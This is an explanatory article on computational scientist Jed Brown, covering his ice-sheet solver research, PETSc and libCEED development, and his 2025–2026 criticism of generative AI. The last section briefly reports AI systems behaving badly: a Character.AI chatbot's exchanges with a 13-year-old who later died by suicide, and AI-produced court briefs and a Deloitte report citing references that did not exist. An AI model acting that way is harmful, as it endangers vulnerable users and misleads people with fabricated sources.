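# Jed Brown: computational scientist, PETSc developer and critic of generative AI

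## Ice-sheet modelling, Argonne and the move to Boulder (to 2015)

Jed Brown is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder who develops solvers, which are algorithms and code for finding the unknowns in very large systems of equations. Scientists and engineers need them to simulate things like flowing ice or deforming metal. He comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because he has publicly criticised generative AI in research and teaching and, in 2026, helped oppose his university's contract with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

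### Who wrote the Parallel Ice Sheet Model

Brown first worked on ice sheets as a student at the University of Alaska Fairbanks. An ice sheet is a continent-sized glacier that flows slowly downhill under its own weight, and the speed of that flow affects how fast the sea rises. The Parallel Ice Sheet Model (PISM) is an open-source program that simulates the flow over decades to many millennia. Researchers had used it in 100 publications by May 2019, only 22% of which had a co-author from Fairbanks, according to *Ice sheet model reaches 100th publication benchmark* from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute.

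Brown was one of several people who developed PISM, according to a short history published by the project's developers, although the University of Colorado Boulder's page *Jed Brown* credits him with having written it while he was in Alaska. By the developers' account, the work began before 2001 with the glaciologist Craig Lingle, who had an Antarctic model in Fortran. The mathematician Ed Bueler joined Lingle in 2001, and Brown sat in on parts of Lingle's course on the basics of glaciology. In 2003 Brown, still an undergraduate, told the group about PETSc, a library of parallel solvers that he has helped develop since 2008. Adopting it meant switching to C++. Brown and Bueler designed the new program's structure together and rebuilt the simplest version of the model, in which all the ice has one temperature. Bueler then added the effect of heat, with help from Brown and Lingle. Brown also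 proposed the name PISM, which replaced Bueler's suggestion of a name that abbreviated to COMMVNISM. He wrote and tested a second solver, for ice that spreads and slides as a sheet, and defended it as his master's project in August 2006. The code went public in September 2006.

PISM's *Authorship* page lists 33 people. It credits Brown as "source code original author" and for the numerics of the sliding solver and the use of PETSc. Constantine Khrulev, who started in 2008, is the "primary source code author". Bueler is listed as former project leader and Lingle as the source of the original flow model. It is therefore fair to say that Brown wrote the first C++ code, provided Bueler shares the credit, but too generous to say that he wrote the program glaciologists run today. Bueler attributes PISM's long life largely to Khrulev's maintenance.

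*The shallow shelf approximation as a "sliding law"* (Bueler and Brown, 2008), finished after Brown had moved to Switzerland, most clearly shows the scientific result of his Alaskan work. Parts of Greenland's interior move less than 10 metres a year, while three of its outlet glaciers exceed 10 kilometres a year. Yet Bueler and Brown noted that no published model of the whole Greenland ice sheet had reported speeds above 100 metres a year. Most such models used the shallow ice approximation, in which layers of ice shear over one another and each column's speed depends only on the local thickness and slope. Modellers had added sliding by letting a column slide once its base reached the melting point. This made the speed jump between neighbouring columns. Because ice is incompressible, the jump produced unbounded vertical speeds, and a finer grid made the answer worse.

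Bueler and Brown calculated the sliding speed with a different set of equations, the shallow shelf approximation, in which each column also pulls on its neighbours. Sliding then starts where the wet sediment under the ice is too weak to hold it, and fades out smoothly at the edges. The model averages the two speeds, giving more weight to the sliding solution where sliding is fast. Bueler and Brown acknowledged that fully three-dimensional equations describe the forces more completely, but nobody had yet solved them for a whole ice sheet at high resolution. PISM's developers say the paper is the most cited of those about the model.

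Brown's master's project also dealt with how to tell whether such a program solves its equations correctly, a question he would keep returning to. Computational scientists call this check verification, as distinct from validation, which checks that the equations describe reality well enough for the purpose. Verification ideally uses a case with a known exact answer, but the known answers for sliding ice were too simple to expose mistakes. In *Verifying PISM, once known as "COMMVNISM"*, Brown, Bueler and Lingle (2006) first chose a non-trivial ice thickness and velocity, then worked out what friction at the base would make that velocity an exact solution. Given that friction, the program should return the chosen velocity, and any difference is error.

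### From a flow law to a linear system

The equations in question are partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate a quantity's rates of change in space and time. One of PISM's reads

∂H/∂t = M − S − ∇·Q

where H is the thickness of the ice, M the rate at which snow adds to it, S the rate of melting at the base, and Q the flow of ice past a point. The last term is the net outflow. Ice thickens where snowfall exceeds melting and outflow together.

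Finding Q requires the velocity, which comes from a second PDE that balances gravity against the ice's resistance to deforming. This equation is difficult because the viscosity of ice, unlike that of honey, depends on how fast it is deforming (its strain rate) as well as on its temperature. Bueler and Brown use the standard relation, Glen's flow law, in which viscosity varies as the strain rate to the power (1/n) − 1. With the usual n = 3, that power is −2/3, so if the strain rate rises eightfold, viscosity falls to 8^(−2/3) = 1/4 of its previous value. Stress is proportional to viscosity times strain rate, so it only doubles. This means that doubling the stress makes ice deform eight times as fast.

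The equations are hard to solve for several reasons. The viscosity depends on the velocity, which is unknown, so one linear solve is not enough. Soft, fast ice lies next to stiff, slow ice that can be thousands of times more viscous. Where ice barely deforms, the formula for viscosity approaches infinity, so programmers add a small constant to keep it finite. Ice sheets are also very thin relative to their width, so each piece of ice is coupled far more strongly to the ice above and below it than to the ice beside it.

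A computer can't work with the velocity at infinitely many points, so the finite element method divides the region into small cells, called elements, and approximates the velocity in each by a polynomial. A few values at fixed points, called nodes, determine each polynomial. The method then requires the PDE to hold only in a weighted average around each node. This gives one algebraic equation per unknown, and together these equations form the system F(u) = 0, where u is the list of all the unknowns. For a trial u, F(u) is the residual, the amount by which the equations fail to balance.

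The obvious way to solve these equations is Picard iteration, which Brown's 2006 solver used. It starts with a guessed velocity, computes the viscosity from it, solves for a new velocity with that viscosity held fixed, and repeats. Newton's method also accounts for how the viscosity will change. It repeatedly solves J δu = −F(u) for a correction δu and replaces u with u + δu, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to every unknown.

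Glen's law with a single unknown illustrates the difference between Picard iteration and Newton's method. In units where stress is the cube root of strain rate, the strain rate at which stress equals 2 is 8. Starting from a guess of 1, Picard iteration gives 2, 3.17, 4.32 and 5.31, while Newton's method gives 4, 7.12, 7.97 and 8.00. In a real problem, Newton's method can stall far from the answer, so its users put effort into finding a good first guess, often by solving the problem on a coarse grid.

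Each Newton step still requires solving a linear system with perhaps millions of unknowns. Direct elimination is usually too slow and takes too much memory. Krylov methods build an approximate solution from the right-hand side b and the products Jb, J(Jb) and so on, so they need only a way to multiply by the matrix J. Brown (2010) wrote in *Efficient Nonlinear Solvers for Nodal High-Order Finite Elements in 3D* that, as a rule of thumb, the number of iterations grows as the square root of the condition number, a measure of how unevenly the matrix stretches different inputs. For equations of this type, the condition number grows with the inverse square of the element width and the fourth power of the polynomial order. Halving the element width therefore roughly doubles the number of iterations, and doubling the polynomial order roughly quadruples it.

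A preconditioner counters that growth by applying a quick approximate solution step in each iteration, which leaves the Krylov method with a better-behaved matrix. Choosing one involves a trade-off between many quick iterations and a few slow ones, and much of Brown's research has been about improving that trade-off.

### The ETH years

Brown earned his doctorate at ETH Zürich's laboratory of hydraulics, hydrology and glaciology. The library catalogued his 2011 thesis, *Computational methods for ice flow simulation*, under his longer name, Jedediah Aspen Kallen-Brown. The same surname appears on some of the early papers in PISM's *References*. The thesis's subject headings in the catalogue include finite elements, polythermal glaciers (which contain both cold ice and ice at its melting point) and Jakobshavn, in Greenland. He published his solver research from those years separately, with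 detailed measurements.

The 2010 paper starts from the fact that most engineers use elements of order two or below, even though higher-order polynomials give more accuracy for the same number of unknowns when the solution is smooth. In a brick-shaped element of order k, all (k + 1)³ unknowns interact, so the element contributes (k + 1)⁶ matrix entries, which is 64 at order one and 46,656 at order five. Fetching these entries from memory is often slower than the arithmetic, so multiplication by a stored matrix could use less than 5% of the peak computing speed on Brown's dual-core test processor.

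Brown's remedy was to use two versions of the problem. The code computes the accurate high-order Jacobian's effect on a vector whenever the Krylov method needs it, without storing the Jacobian as a matrix. For the preconditioner, it assembles a much sparser matrix from simple first-order elements built on the same nodes. The pairing of high-order equations with a low-order preconditioner goes back to Steven Orszag in 1980, as Brown acknowledged. Brown extended it to general nonlinear systems, made the Jacobian matrix-free, and gave evidence that the approach is worthwhile at much lower orders than people had thought.

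He compared it with conventional second-order elements on a linear test problem with about 1.8 million unknowns:

| Elements | Stored matrix entries (millions) | Assembly (seconds) | Krylov solve (seconds) | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2, conventional | 111 | 41 | 111 | 34 |
| Order 3, Brown's method | 44.7 | 25 | 73 | 23 |
| Order 5, Brown's method | 44.7 | 24 | 119 | 41 |
| Order 7, Brown's method | 44.3 | 23 | 117 | 49 |

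Storage stays flat as the order rises, and even at order seven the total time is slightly below that of the conventional method.

His nonlinear test was the p-Laplacian, an equation whose coefficient varies as the gradient of the solution to the power p − 2. It is closely related to the equations for ice flow, and Jouvet, Bueler and colleagues solve two p-Laplace problems at every time step of an ice-sheet simulation in *A nonsmooth Newton multigrid method for a hybrid, shallow model*. Glen's exponent of −2/3 corresponds to p = 4/3, and Brown tested values on either side, 1.5 and 1.2. At 1.2, with 226,981 unknowns, the fastest run took 333 seconds. It solved the early Newton steps only roughly, which raised the number of Newton steps from 13 to 21 but cut the Krylov iterations from 667 to 386, saving 41 seconds compared with solving every step accurately.

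For the Stokes equations, which describe slow viscous flow, solving with third-order elements took 38 iterations with 4,118 unknowns and 41 with 2.1 million, which is close to ideal. Higher-order elements did less well, taking more than 90 iterations at order seven, and Brown wrote that the matter needed more work. Very flat elements also required more iterations. Sixth-order elements took 80 on a mesh 100,000 times wider than it was tall, against 35 on a regular mesh. This matters for simulating ice sheets, which are much wider than they are thick.

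Brown was already working on a solver for the kind of three-dimensional model that PISM had avoided. He and Barry Smith, a PETSc developer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, presented it that February in a talk, *Textbook multigrid efficiency for hydrostatic ice flow* (Brown and Smith, 2010). Their preconditioner was multigrid, which removes errors of different sizes by working on a series of coarser versions of the problem. To cope with thin ice, they numbered the unknowns column by column, so an approximate step requiring little computation solved each vertical column exactly. On the flattest grids, they coarsened vertically first.

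In a test where viscosity varied by a factor of about 380, Picard iteration with an older preconditioner needed over 100 iterations to cut the residual a hundredfold. Newton's method was almost 10 times faster than Picard, and multigrid preconditioning was about 50 times faster than the older kind at around a million nodes. The solver also converged in a harder case, with a viscosity ratio of 3,800 and ice speeds from half a metre to 46 kilometres a year. Brown had been much less optimistic about multigrid four years earlier, when he dismissed it in his master's defence slides as "probably a waste of time" for a different problem, PISM's two-dimensional sliding equations.

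Brown, Smith and Ahmadia gave the full account in *Achieving Textbook Multigrid Efficiency for Hydrostatic Ice Sheet Flow* (2013). They reported a tenfold drop in the residual per iteration, with total computation equal to a small multiple of one residual evaluation, and showed how the solver scaled on Blue Gene/P, an IBM supercomputer. The code ships with PETSc as a worked example, and *A performance spectrum for parallel computational frameworks that solve PDEs* (2017) used it as a benchmark to compare computing platforms. In slides for two fusion-research meetings, Glasser and Lukin (2013), whose own preconditioner had failed on a strongly nonlinear plasma problem, introduced Brown's 2010 paper on the high-order method under the heading "The Jed Brown Fix".

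### Argonne, Boulder and the honours

Brown joined Argonne National Laboratory, the home of PETSc, as a postdoctoral researcher in 2011. The laboratory named him an Argonne Scholar in 2012 and promoted him to assistant computational mathematician in 2013. While there, he also held an adjunct post at Boulder.

Brown received two individual early-career awards in 2014. The Junior Scientist Prize, from the supercomputing group (SIAG/SC) of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM), rewards research on algorithms for parallel scientific computing. The Young Achiever award, from the IEEE Technical Committee on Scalable Computing (TCSC), is for work on computing that scales to large machines. He also shared the 2015 SIAM/ACM Prize in Computational Science and Engineering, which he marks "PETSc team" on his home page. SIAM and the Association for Computing Machinery give that prize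 jointly for mathematical and computational tools for solving scientific and engineering problems. On the same page he lists a Piolet d'Or, a mountaineering award, for a first ascent in China.

He moved to the Boulder faculty in 2015 as an assistant professor of computer science. His first courses there covered performance analysis in high-performance computing in the spring and topics in computational science and engineering in the autumn.

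## Building PETSc and libCEED (2008 to 2026)

A scientist who uses PETSc writes the code for the equations, and the library supplies the code that solves them on many processors at once. *Toward Performance-Portable PETSc for GPU-based Exascale Systems* (Mills, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes the four parts of a typical program. The scientist sets up the mesh and the starting data, writes a function that computes the residual F(u), writes another that computes the Jacobian, and calls a solver. For processes that change over time, PETSc also has time-steppers, which calculate the solution at one moment from the solution at the moment before.

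The scientist's two functions don't depend on which solver calls them, so users can switch solvers with a command-line option. A glaciologist, for instance, can try multigrid in place of an older preconditioner without changing the code for the physics of ice.

Brown is one of many people who have developed PETSc. The 2022 edition of its manual lists 34 authors, including Barry Smith, with whom he wrote the ice-sheet solver, and Matthew Knepley of the University at Buffalo. In a 2013 paper, Brown and Peter Brune described a way to reuse an old Jacobian over several Newton steps, with corrections that take little computation as the solution changes. He is also the second author, after Junchao Zhang of Argonne, of a 2022 paper on PetscSF, the part of PETSc that moves data between processors. When several processors need the same value, PetscSF treats one copy as the root and the others as leaves,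 and uses these links to determine which messages to send.

### Moving to graphics processors

Graphics processing units (GPUs) can do far more arithmetic per second than ordinary processors (CPUs), and the newest American supercomputers get most of their speed from GPUs. But manufacturers favour different ways of programming them. NVIDIA has CUDA, AMD has HIP and Intel uses a version of SYCL, so a simulation written for one company's GPUs may not run on another's.

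PETSc's separation of equations from solvers helped here. Mills and colleagues explain that a scientist can write the two functions in one of these programming systems while PETSc's solvers use another, because both work on the same numbers in GPU memory. PETSc can hold a copy of a vector or matrix in both CPU and GPU memory. It tracks which copy is current and transfers data only when an operation needs it. Operations without a GPU version run on the CPU, so the developers could convert them one at a time. They advised users to work gradually too, running the old and new versions of each function side by side during a solve to catch discrepancies.

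One of their tests simulated fluid in a square box with a sliding lid, using 37.8 million unknowns and nine levels of multigrid. It ran on one node of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The node had 42 available CPU cores and six GPUs. With a V-cycle, which goes from the finest grid to the coarsest and back once, the multigrid preconditioner ran 6.5 times faster on the GPUs than on the CPUs alone.

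The GPUs were inefficient on the coarse grids, because starting a GPU operation takes a fixed time however little work there is. They took about as long on one grid as on another with 237 times fewer unknowns. With a W-cycle, which visits the coarse grids many more times, the all-GPU solver was only 15% faster than the CPUs. Moving the five coarsest levels to the CPUs raised the speedup to 4.3 times. All these runs used 24 processes, which left 18 CPU cores idle in the CPU-only case, so the figures may slightly overstate the GPUs' advantage.

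Gains were smaller for OpenFOAM, a separate fluid-flow program that used PETSc only for its linear solvers. A test ran four times faster with PETSc's GPU solvers than with OpenFOAM's own CPU solvers on one process, but only 1.4 times faster on 24 processes, with four to each GPU.

### Matrix-free methods and libCEED

Faster arithmetic is of little use if the processor is waiting for data. When a solver multiplies by a stored sparse matrix, it fetches 12 bytes for each entry, eight for the number and four for its position, and does two operations with them, or one for every six bytes. Modern processors can do ten or more operations in the time they take to fetch one byte, so they run at less than 2% of their peak speed on this task, as Brown, Barra and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Performance-Portable Solid Mechanics via Matrix-Free p-Multigrid*.

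High-order elements make this worse, because an element of order p contributes (p + 1)⁶ matrix entries, which is 4,096 at p = 3 and 262,144 at p = 7. Matrix-free methods, like the one in Brown's 2010 solver, avoid fetching these entries.

libCEED makes this approach available to other programs. It came out of the Center for Efficient Exascale Discretizations (CEED), part of the US Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project, and its first version dates from January 2018, according to libCEED's release notes. Its developers wanted a new "format" for high-order problems to replace the sparse matrix, as they put it in *Efficient Exascale Discretizations* (2021). The format breaks a matrix A into a chain of simpler operations:

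A = Pᵀ Eᵀ Bᵀ D B E P

To multiply A by a vector, the program works through the chain from right to left:

1. P fetches the values that each processor needs from the others. PETSc handles this step.
2. E gathers the values at each element's nodes. A node that several elements share gets copied into each of them.
3. B interpolates from the nodes to the quadrature points, which are the points inside an element where the program samples an integral. It gives the solution there, its derivatives, or both.
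4. D applies the physics at each quadrature point separately, for example by turning a strain into a stress.
5. Bᵀ, Eᵀ and Pᵀ reverse the first three steps. They turn the results into contributions to each node, add up the contributions from neighbouring elements, and send the totals back to the processors that own them.

The program stores small tables of interpolation weights, lists of each element's nodes, and a few numbers per quadrature point that describe the material and the element's shape. CEED calls this partial assembly. The program repeats the interpolation and summing in every multiplication.

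Sum factorisation makes interpolation fast enough for high orders to be practical. On a brick-shaped element, the program can interpolate along one direction at a time. At p = 7, with eight quadrature points in each direction, this takes three passes of 8⁴ = 4,096 multiplications, or 12,288 in total. Computing each of the 512 values directly from all 512 nodes would take 262,144.

Users of libCEED write the physics in step four as an ordinary C function for a single point. They can test it on a CPU with a normal debugger, then run the same code on an NVIDIA, AMD or Intel GPU by changing an option. Some GPU versions sacrifice bit-for-bit reproducibility for speed. CEED's guide to the library warns users about this and marks the versions whose results are reproducible.

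*libCEED* (2021), the library's main paper, lists Brown first among its 14 authors. Jeremy Thompson, a colleague at Boulder, is the first of 64 code contributors listed by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

### p-multigrid and the 2022 solid mechanics study

A matrix-free solver still needs a preconditioner, and many good ones require the matrix entries. Brown and colleagues used p-multigrid, which Einar Rønquist and Anthony Patera developed in the 1980s. Where other kinds of multigrid make a problem coarser by merging elements, p-multigrid keeps the elements and lowers their polynomial order. Each cycle has several steps:

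- Reduce the rapidly varying part of the error with a few cheap matrix-free steps, known as smoothing.
- Pass the remaining residual to the lower-order problem and solve that for a correction.
- Add the correction to the high-order solution and smooth again.

Going from order two to order one cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of eight and the number of entries in an assembled matrix by a factor of nearly 20. At order one, the solver does assemble a matrix and passes it to algebraic multigrid, which builds still coarser problems from the matrix entries alone.

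The study applied this to solid mechanics, where engineers mostly use low-order elements and stored matrices. The main test object was a curved, porous lattice of a kind that interests researchers in 3D printing, made of a simulated rubber-like material. The simulation fixed one side and pushed on the other until the lattice had shrunk by about 12%. The researchers measured the error in the largest displacement in two directions and in the stored elastic energy, against a much finer simulation of a smaller lattice:

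| Element order | Unknowns (millions) | Displacement error, x (%) | Displacement error, y (%) | Energy error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8.88 | 11.52 | 9.70 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.67 | 8.66 | 7.36 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.15 | 2.94 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.85 | 4.34 | 6.15 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2.54 | 2.64 | 4.82 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.09 | 3.96 |

Order-two elements needed 0.84 million unknowns to get all three errors below 5%, while order-one elements needed between 1.0 and 4.0 million. High-order elements did better even though the solution has sharp stress peaks at corners and edges, which remove their usual advantage as the mesh gets very fine. But in a separate test on a block with a round hole, raising the order while keeping straight-sided elements eventually made the answer worse, because the simulation was resolving false stress peaks at corners that the real hole doesn't have.

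The next comparison was the speed of one multiplication by the Jacobian on Lassen, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with NVIDIA V100 GPUs. For order-one elements, the stored matrix had about 63 entries, or 756 bytes, per unknown and processed nearly 1 billion unknowns a second, close to the limit set by memory speed. The matrix-free version at order two needed about 140 bytes per unknown and processed roughly 3 billion unknowns a second, about half its theoretical limit. Raising the order made the matrix-free method more efficient and the stored matrix less efficient, and the stored matrix ran out of memory on smaller problems.

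Brown and colleagues timed complete solves on Summit and Lassen, on Perlmutter, which has newer NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and on Crusher, a test system for the Frontier supercomputer with AMD MI250X GPUs. A solve took five to seven Newton steps, each with 9 to 25 Krylov iterations. With order-three elements, one Perlmutter node with four GPUs could solve for 24 million unknowns in about 10 seconds, and eight nodes could solve for 192 million in the same time. Switching from order one to order two on the same mesh gave eight times as many unknowns but only roughly doubled the computing time.

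They concluded that the approach often cuts the computing resources needed to reach the accuracy engineers need by a factor of ten. This figure combines the benefits of using fewer unknowns for a given accuracy and fewer computing resources per unknown. The timed solves of the lattice all used the matrix-free method, so the study did not directly compare complete conventional and matrix-free solves. The evidence for each advantage is good, but the combined gain will vary with the problem.

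The main limitation is thin objects. When the researchers made the lattice walls a quarter as thick, which stretched the elements, order-two p-multigrid needed 52 iterations instead of 8. This happened even with an exact solver at order one, which suggests that the smoothing step was the cause. Algebraic multigrid applied directly to the full order-two matrix took 55, so p-multigrid had almost no advantage in iterations. Flat elements had also slowed Brown's 2010 solver. For thin shells, he and his colleagues suggested direct solvers or a different family of preconditioners. Efficiency also fell for the largest problems on Crusher, which they traced to the network.

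### A test on ordinary processors in 2026

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Sweet Spot*, cite the 2022 study but worked on CPUs and with a different library, MFEM. They found that MFEM's matrix-free code for elasticity didn't use sum factorisation, so its cost per element still grew as (p + 1)⁶. They added that and three other known optimisations, then simulated a beam made of two materials. These are their results for 51 million unknowns on a 64-core Huawei processor:

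| Element order | Stored matrix (seconds) | Original matrix-free (seconds) | Optimised matrix-free (seconds) | Stored matrix (GB) | Matrix-free (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 88.3 | 26.3 | 141 | 196 |
| 2 | 118.6 | 42.9 | 12.1 | 322 | 79 |
| 4 | Out of memory | 40.2 | 8.4 | Over 512 | 40 |
| 8 | Out of memory | 161.0 | 10.4 | Over 512 | 33 |

These results, from a group with no part in libCEED, support the case for matrix-free methods at order two and above. They also show that avoiding the matrix doesn't always save time or memory. At order one, MFEM's original matrix-free code was slower than using a stored matrix, and even the optimised version used 39% more memory. A likely reason is that the program stores data at 27 quadrature points per element, while each order-one element adds only about one node to the mesh. At order eight, there are about two quadrature points per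 node.

The best order also depends on what one measures. In a smaller test, the optimised multiplication handled the most unknowns per second at about order six, but the complete solve was fastest at order four. Chang and colleagues studied smooth problems on regular meshes and accept that low orders may still be better for objects with sharp corners or thin parts. They suggest porting their optimisations to libCEED.

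### PhyPID, Ratel and HONEE

Brown's research group at Boulder, PhyPID (Physical Prediction, Inference, and Design), has members from several departments. The group describes its purpose as research on "fast algorithms and robust community software" for computational science and engineering. Prediction means running a model forward from known conditions, inference means working back from incomplete measurements to quantities that are hard to observe, and design means using models to choose between options. The group says it tries to learn enough about each scientific field, including its culture, to work with the people in it. When it assesses a method, it considers the human effort required as well as the computing time.

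Two of the group's codes, Ratel for simulating solids and HONEE for simulating fluids, grew out of small demonstration programs for libCEED, according to *Numerical Computation with libCEED and PETSc* on Thompson's website. In both, libCEED evaluates the equations and PETSc solves them.

Ratel has eight authors, all at Boulder, including Brown, Thompson, Zachary Atkins, Leila Ghaffari and Rezgar Shakeri. It covers elastic, plastic and porous materials as well as fracture (Atkins, Brown and colleagues, *Ratel*, 2026). It can also represent a solid as a cloud of moving particles, which is useful when the material deforms too much for a mesh. In a talk also titled *Ratel*, Thompson (2026) reported that recent simulations of a mock explosive under compression used about 10 billion such particles.

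Ratel also reduces the mathematics that users must do by hand. In Abaqus, a widely used commercial package, someone adding a new material typically derives and codes the derivatives for the Jacobian, which is a common source of mistakes. Ratel can instead generate the derivatives from the code for the material's energy, a technique called automatic differentiation. In the 2022 study, a small test took 10.7 seconds with automatic derivatives, 11.6 with simple hand-written ones and 9.5 with carefully tuned ones. Rewriting the equations in terms of the deformed shape cut the time to 7.1 seconds, so mathematical skill still helped. Atkins and colleagues acknowledge that MFEM gives users more freedom to reformulate a material model.

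HONEE, the High-Order Navier-Stokes Equation Evaluator, is named after the equations of fluid flow. According to PhyPID's *HONEE* page, it focuses on simulations that resolve detailed motion in a flow, such as turbulent eddies, and runs on all three makes of GPU. James Wright has done much of the recent work recorded in PhyPID's public change log.

People outside the group use libCEED too. Thompson (2025), in *Ratel Solid Mechanics for the Exascale Era*, lists Palace, Amazon's program for designing quantum circuits, and RDycore, a model of river flow. Such reuse was one of the library's aims. In a 2021 conference poster, Barra, Thompson and colleagues, including Brown, complained that fast high-order code was often tied so closely to one specialised package that it was hard to move to a new application or machine. According to the 2022 study, the engineers who write material models also need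 code that is simple to test and debug, because they are often not expert programmers.

Brown and his colleagues have published papers on libCEED and Ratel in the *Journal of Open Source Software*, which links each of its short papers on research software to the code, an archived copy and a public review. The Ratel paper had three reviewers and came out in February 2026, ten months after submission.

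## Criticism of generative AI in research and teaching (2025 to 2026)

By autumn 2025, while the Ratel paper was in review, Brown was publicly criticising generative AI, mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict and produce text, as in ChatGPT. His criticism goes back at least to a syllabus for that semester, a position paper from 5 September and a series of posts on Bluesky. He doesn't describe an event that changed his mind in any of these, so he may have held the same views for years.

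The posts mostly respond to news. On 21 September, Brown (2025) shared a report about a Character.AI chatbot's exchanges with a 13-year-old girl who later died by suicide, and commented that the purpose of a system is what it does. He later wrote about court briefs with fraudulent citations, a Deloitte report with references that didn't exist, and immigration officers' use of facial recognition. He often asks what would happen to a person who did the same. He argued that a law clerk who kept inventing citations would lose the job, and that no employer would keep the clerk on for a lower wage. The posts from mid-September to early November 2025 deal with systems already in use and don't discuss catastrophic risk or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

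### The position paper

*Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a position paper by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, argues that AI companies are harming universities and that universities can refuse to cooperate. Brown is the fourteenth of its 18 authors, most of whom work in the Netherlands. The paper appeared first as a preprint and then, in 2026, in the journal *Digital Culture and Education*. The journal does not identify who wrote which part, so the paper is good evidence of what Brown was willing to sign but not of his own reasoning.

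The group argues that "AI" can mean anything from a field of study to a single program, and that companies benefit from the confusion because a vague, impressive term is hard to scrutinise. It also rejects common assumptions, including that AI is inevitable, that the present wave of hype is unlike earlier ones, and that all students either cheat with AI or need it.

Olivia Guest, the lead author, and her co-author Iris van Rooij explained the historical comparison with tobacco in Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*. Tobacco companies funded university research and used it to present their products as healthy. The AI industry now funds much academic research on AI, and van Rooij fears that this will distort the results in a similar way. In teaching, Guest worries most that students who learn through automation won't understand how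 things work, and so won't be able to fix them when they break.

The group recommends five principles for research:

- Honesty: researchers disclose their use of AI and make no unfounded claims about what it can do.
- Scrupulousness: they use only products whose function is well specified and which someone has validated for that particular scientific use.
- Transparency: the technology is open source and other people can reproduce its results.
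- Independence: AI companies' interests don't shape the research, and researchers declare conflicts of interest.
- Responsibility: the technology doesn't harm people, animals or the environment, or break the law.

The most direct reply is *Against the "Against"* (2025), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index written with help from ChatGPT. The blogger accepts that uncritical use is dangerous but accuses the group of treating all use as uncritical. The blogger's examples of careful use include students questioning a statistical model's assumptions and researchers who aren't native English speakers polishing their prose so that reviewers judge the ideas.

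This is only partly fair, since the five principles do separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. But they are much stricter than the word "uncritical" suggests. ChatGPT is a closed commercial product, so it fails the transparency principle however carefully a researcher checks its answers. Someone who thinks disclosure and checking are enough will disagree with the group about a lot.

### "AI" as a label

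Brown himself argues that "AI" names a culture more than a defined technology, and that the label crowds out established numerical methods. The idea that AI is a culture is decades old. *70 years of AI hype* (2025) collects some of the older passages that the position paper quotes, including one from a 1985 essay in which Tom Athanasiou described AI's culture as thriving on exaggeration and refusing to examine its failures.

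Brown's teaching shows the connection with numerical methods more clearly. *Syllabus* (Brown, 2025), for a course on numerical computation, puts "AI" in quotation marks throughout. It describes interpolation and linear regression, two standard ways to fit a curve to data, as algorithms that turn data and "an important subjective choice" into functions. The choice is which family of curves to fit. This description also fits a neural network, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, although it has far more adjustable numbers. Someone who thinks of a neural network this way will ask what choice its designers made and where the fit fails, as they would with any other curve.

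However, the things grouped under a loose label are still real. "Large language model" is a reasonably precise term, and whether such a model can write a correct program doesn't depend on what people call it. Critics can also misuse a vague word. Brown's posts discuss both facial recognition and chatbots, but these fail in different ways, and evidence against one is little evidence against the other. The two fields also overlap, since Ratel depends on automatic differentiation and GPUs, as does neural network training. The claim about crowding out is more promising, but it would need figures on money, jobs and attention to support it.

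### Brittleness and validation

Brown's most distinctive argument comes from his own field. A model is brittle if small changes to a question that shouldn't matter make its answers much worse. In a post on 10 October 2025, Brown described two responses to brittleness. Developers can treat it as an embarrassment and hide it with more training or better prompts. Or they can accept that the model has failed validation, because its benchmark score didn't measure what people thought it did, and either restrict what the model is used for or start over. He wrote that science demands the second response.

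This is the standard engineers apply to simulations. If a model of a beam gave good answers for steel but nonsense after a small change in the beam's length, they would work out where it could be trusted and use it only there, rather than quote its average score on a set of beams.

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) cites a study in which Mirzadeh and colleagues took school-level mathematics problems on which LLMs scored well and changed only the names or the numbers. Performance collapsed, which suggested that the models were partly recalling familiar problems. The models dated from 2024, so the result shows how a benchmark can mislead, but not how brittle current models are.

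There are two good replies to Brown. First, further training doesn't necessarily conceal a model's errors. Engineers also improve simulations after finding errors, and the test is whether the improvement holds up on new cases that the developers didn't train on. Second, users can do without a reliable model if they have a reliable way to check each answer and discard the bad ones.

Mathematics is the clearest example. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a language for stating proofs precisely, a computer can check every step. A reader can accept a proof that passes this check without knowing how often the model fails. People still need to confirm that the formal statement is the conjecture they had in mind.

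Programming is a less clear-cut case, because tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. But LLMs already let people produce software faster. *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* (Smith, 2026), written for the *Journal of Open Source Software*, says that code that once took three months can now sometimes take three days or even three hours.

The journal changed what it accepts because AI can write software quickly, which counts against the broadest of Brown's remarks. On 30 September he placed most of AI's "glorious, magnificent abilities" somewhere between wildly oversold and outright scams. That may be true of many products.

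Brown also wrote on 22 September that an LLM has no representation of ideas, certainty or factuality, and that it remixes words in a way that people often perceive as true. This poorly explains how LLMs can write working code, since such code gives the right results regardless of how people perceive it.

The argument about validation still holds. People can check proofs and programs without trusting the model, but that doesn't justify using the same model to summarise legal cases or review papers, where checking an answer properly can take as long as writing it. Brown's advice to restrict what a model is used for fits this well, because it allows tasks whose results people can check.

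### Plagiarism and copyright

Brown distinguishes plagiarism from copyright infringement, two complaints that people often conflate. Plagiarism is a form of scholarly misconduct in which someone deceives readers about where work came from, while copyright infringement is a legal matter. Copying a page of Darwin into an essay without credit is plagiarism, but it infringes nothing because the copyright has expired. Infringement can also occur without plagiarism, as when someone sells unauthorised copies of a new novel with the author's name on the cover. *Aspirational Attribution*, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, likewise treats unattributed copying as the essence of plagiarism.

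Brown argues that LLMs enable plagiarism because their output comes without attribution, let alone attribution to the sources that support it. He says this lets users present other people's work as new and plausibly deny that they meant to. In one post he called this "non-consensual ghost authorship in a blender".

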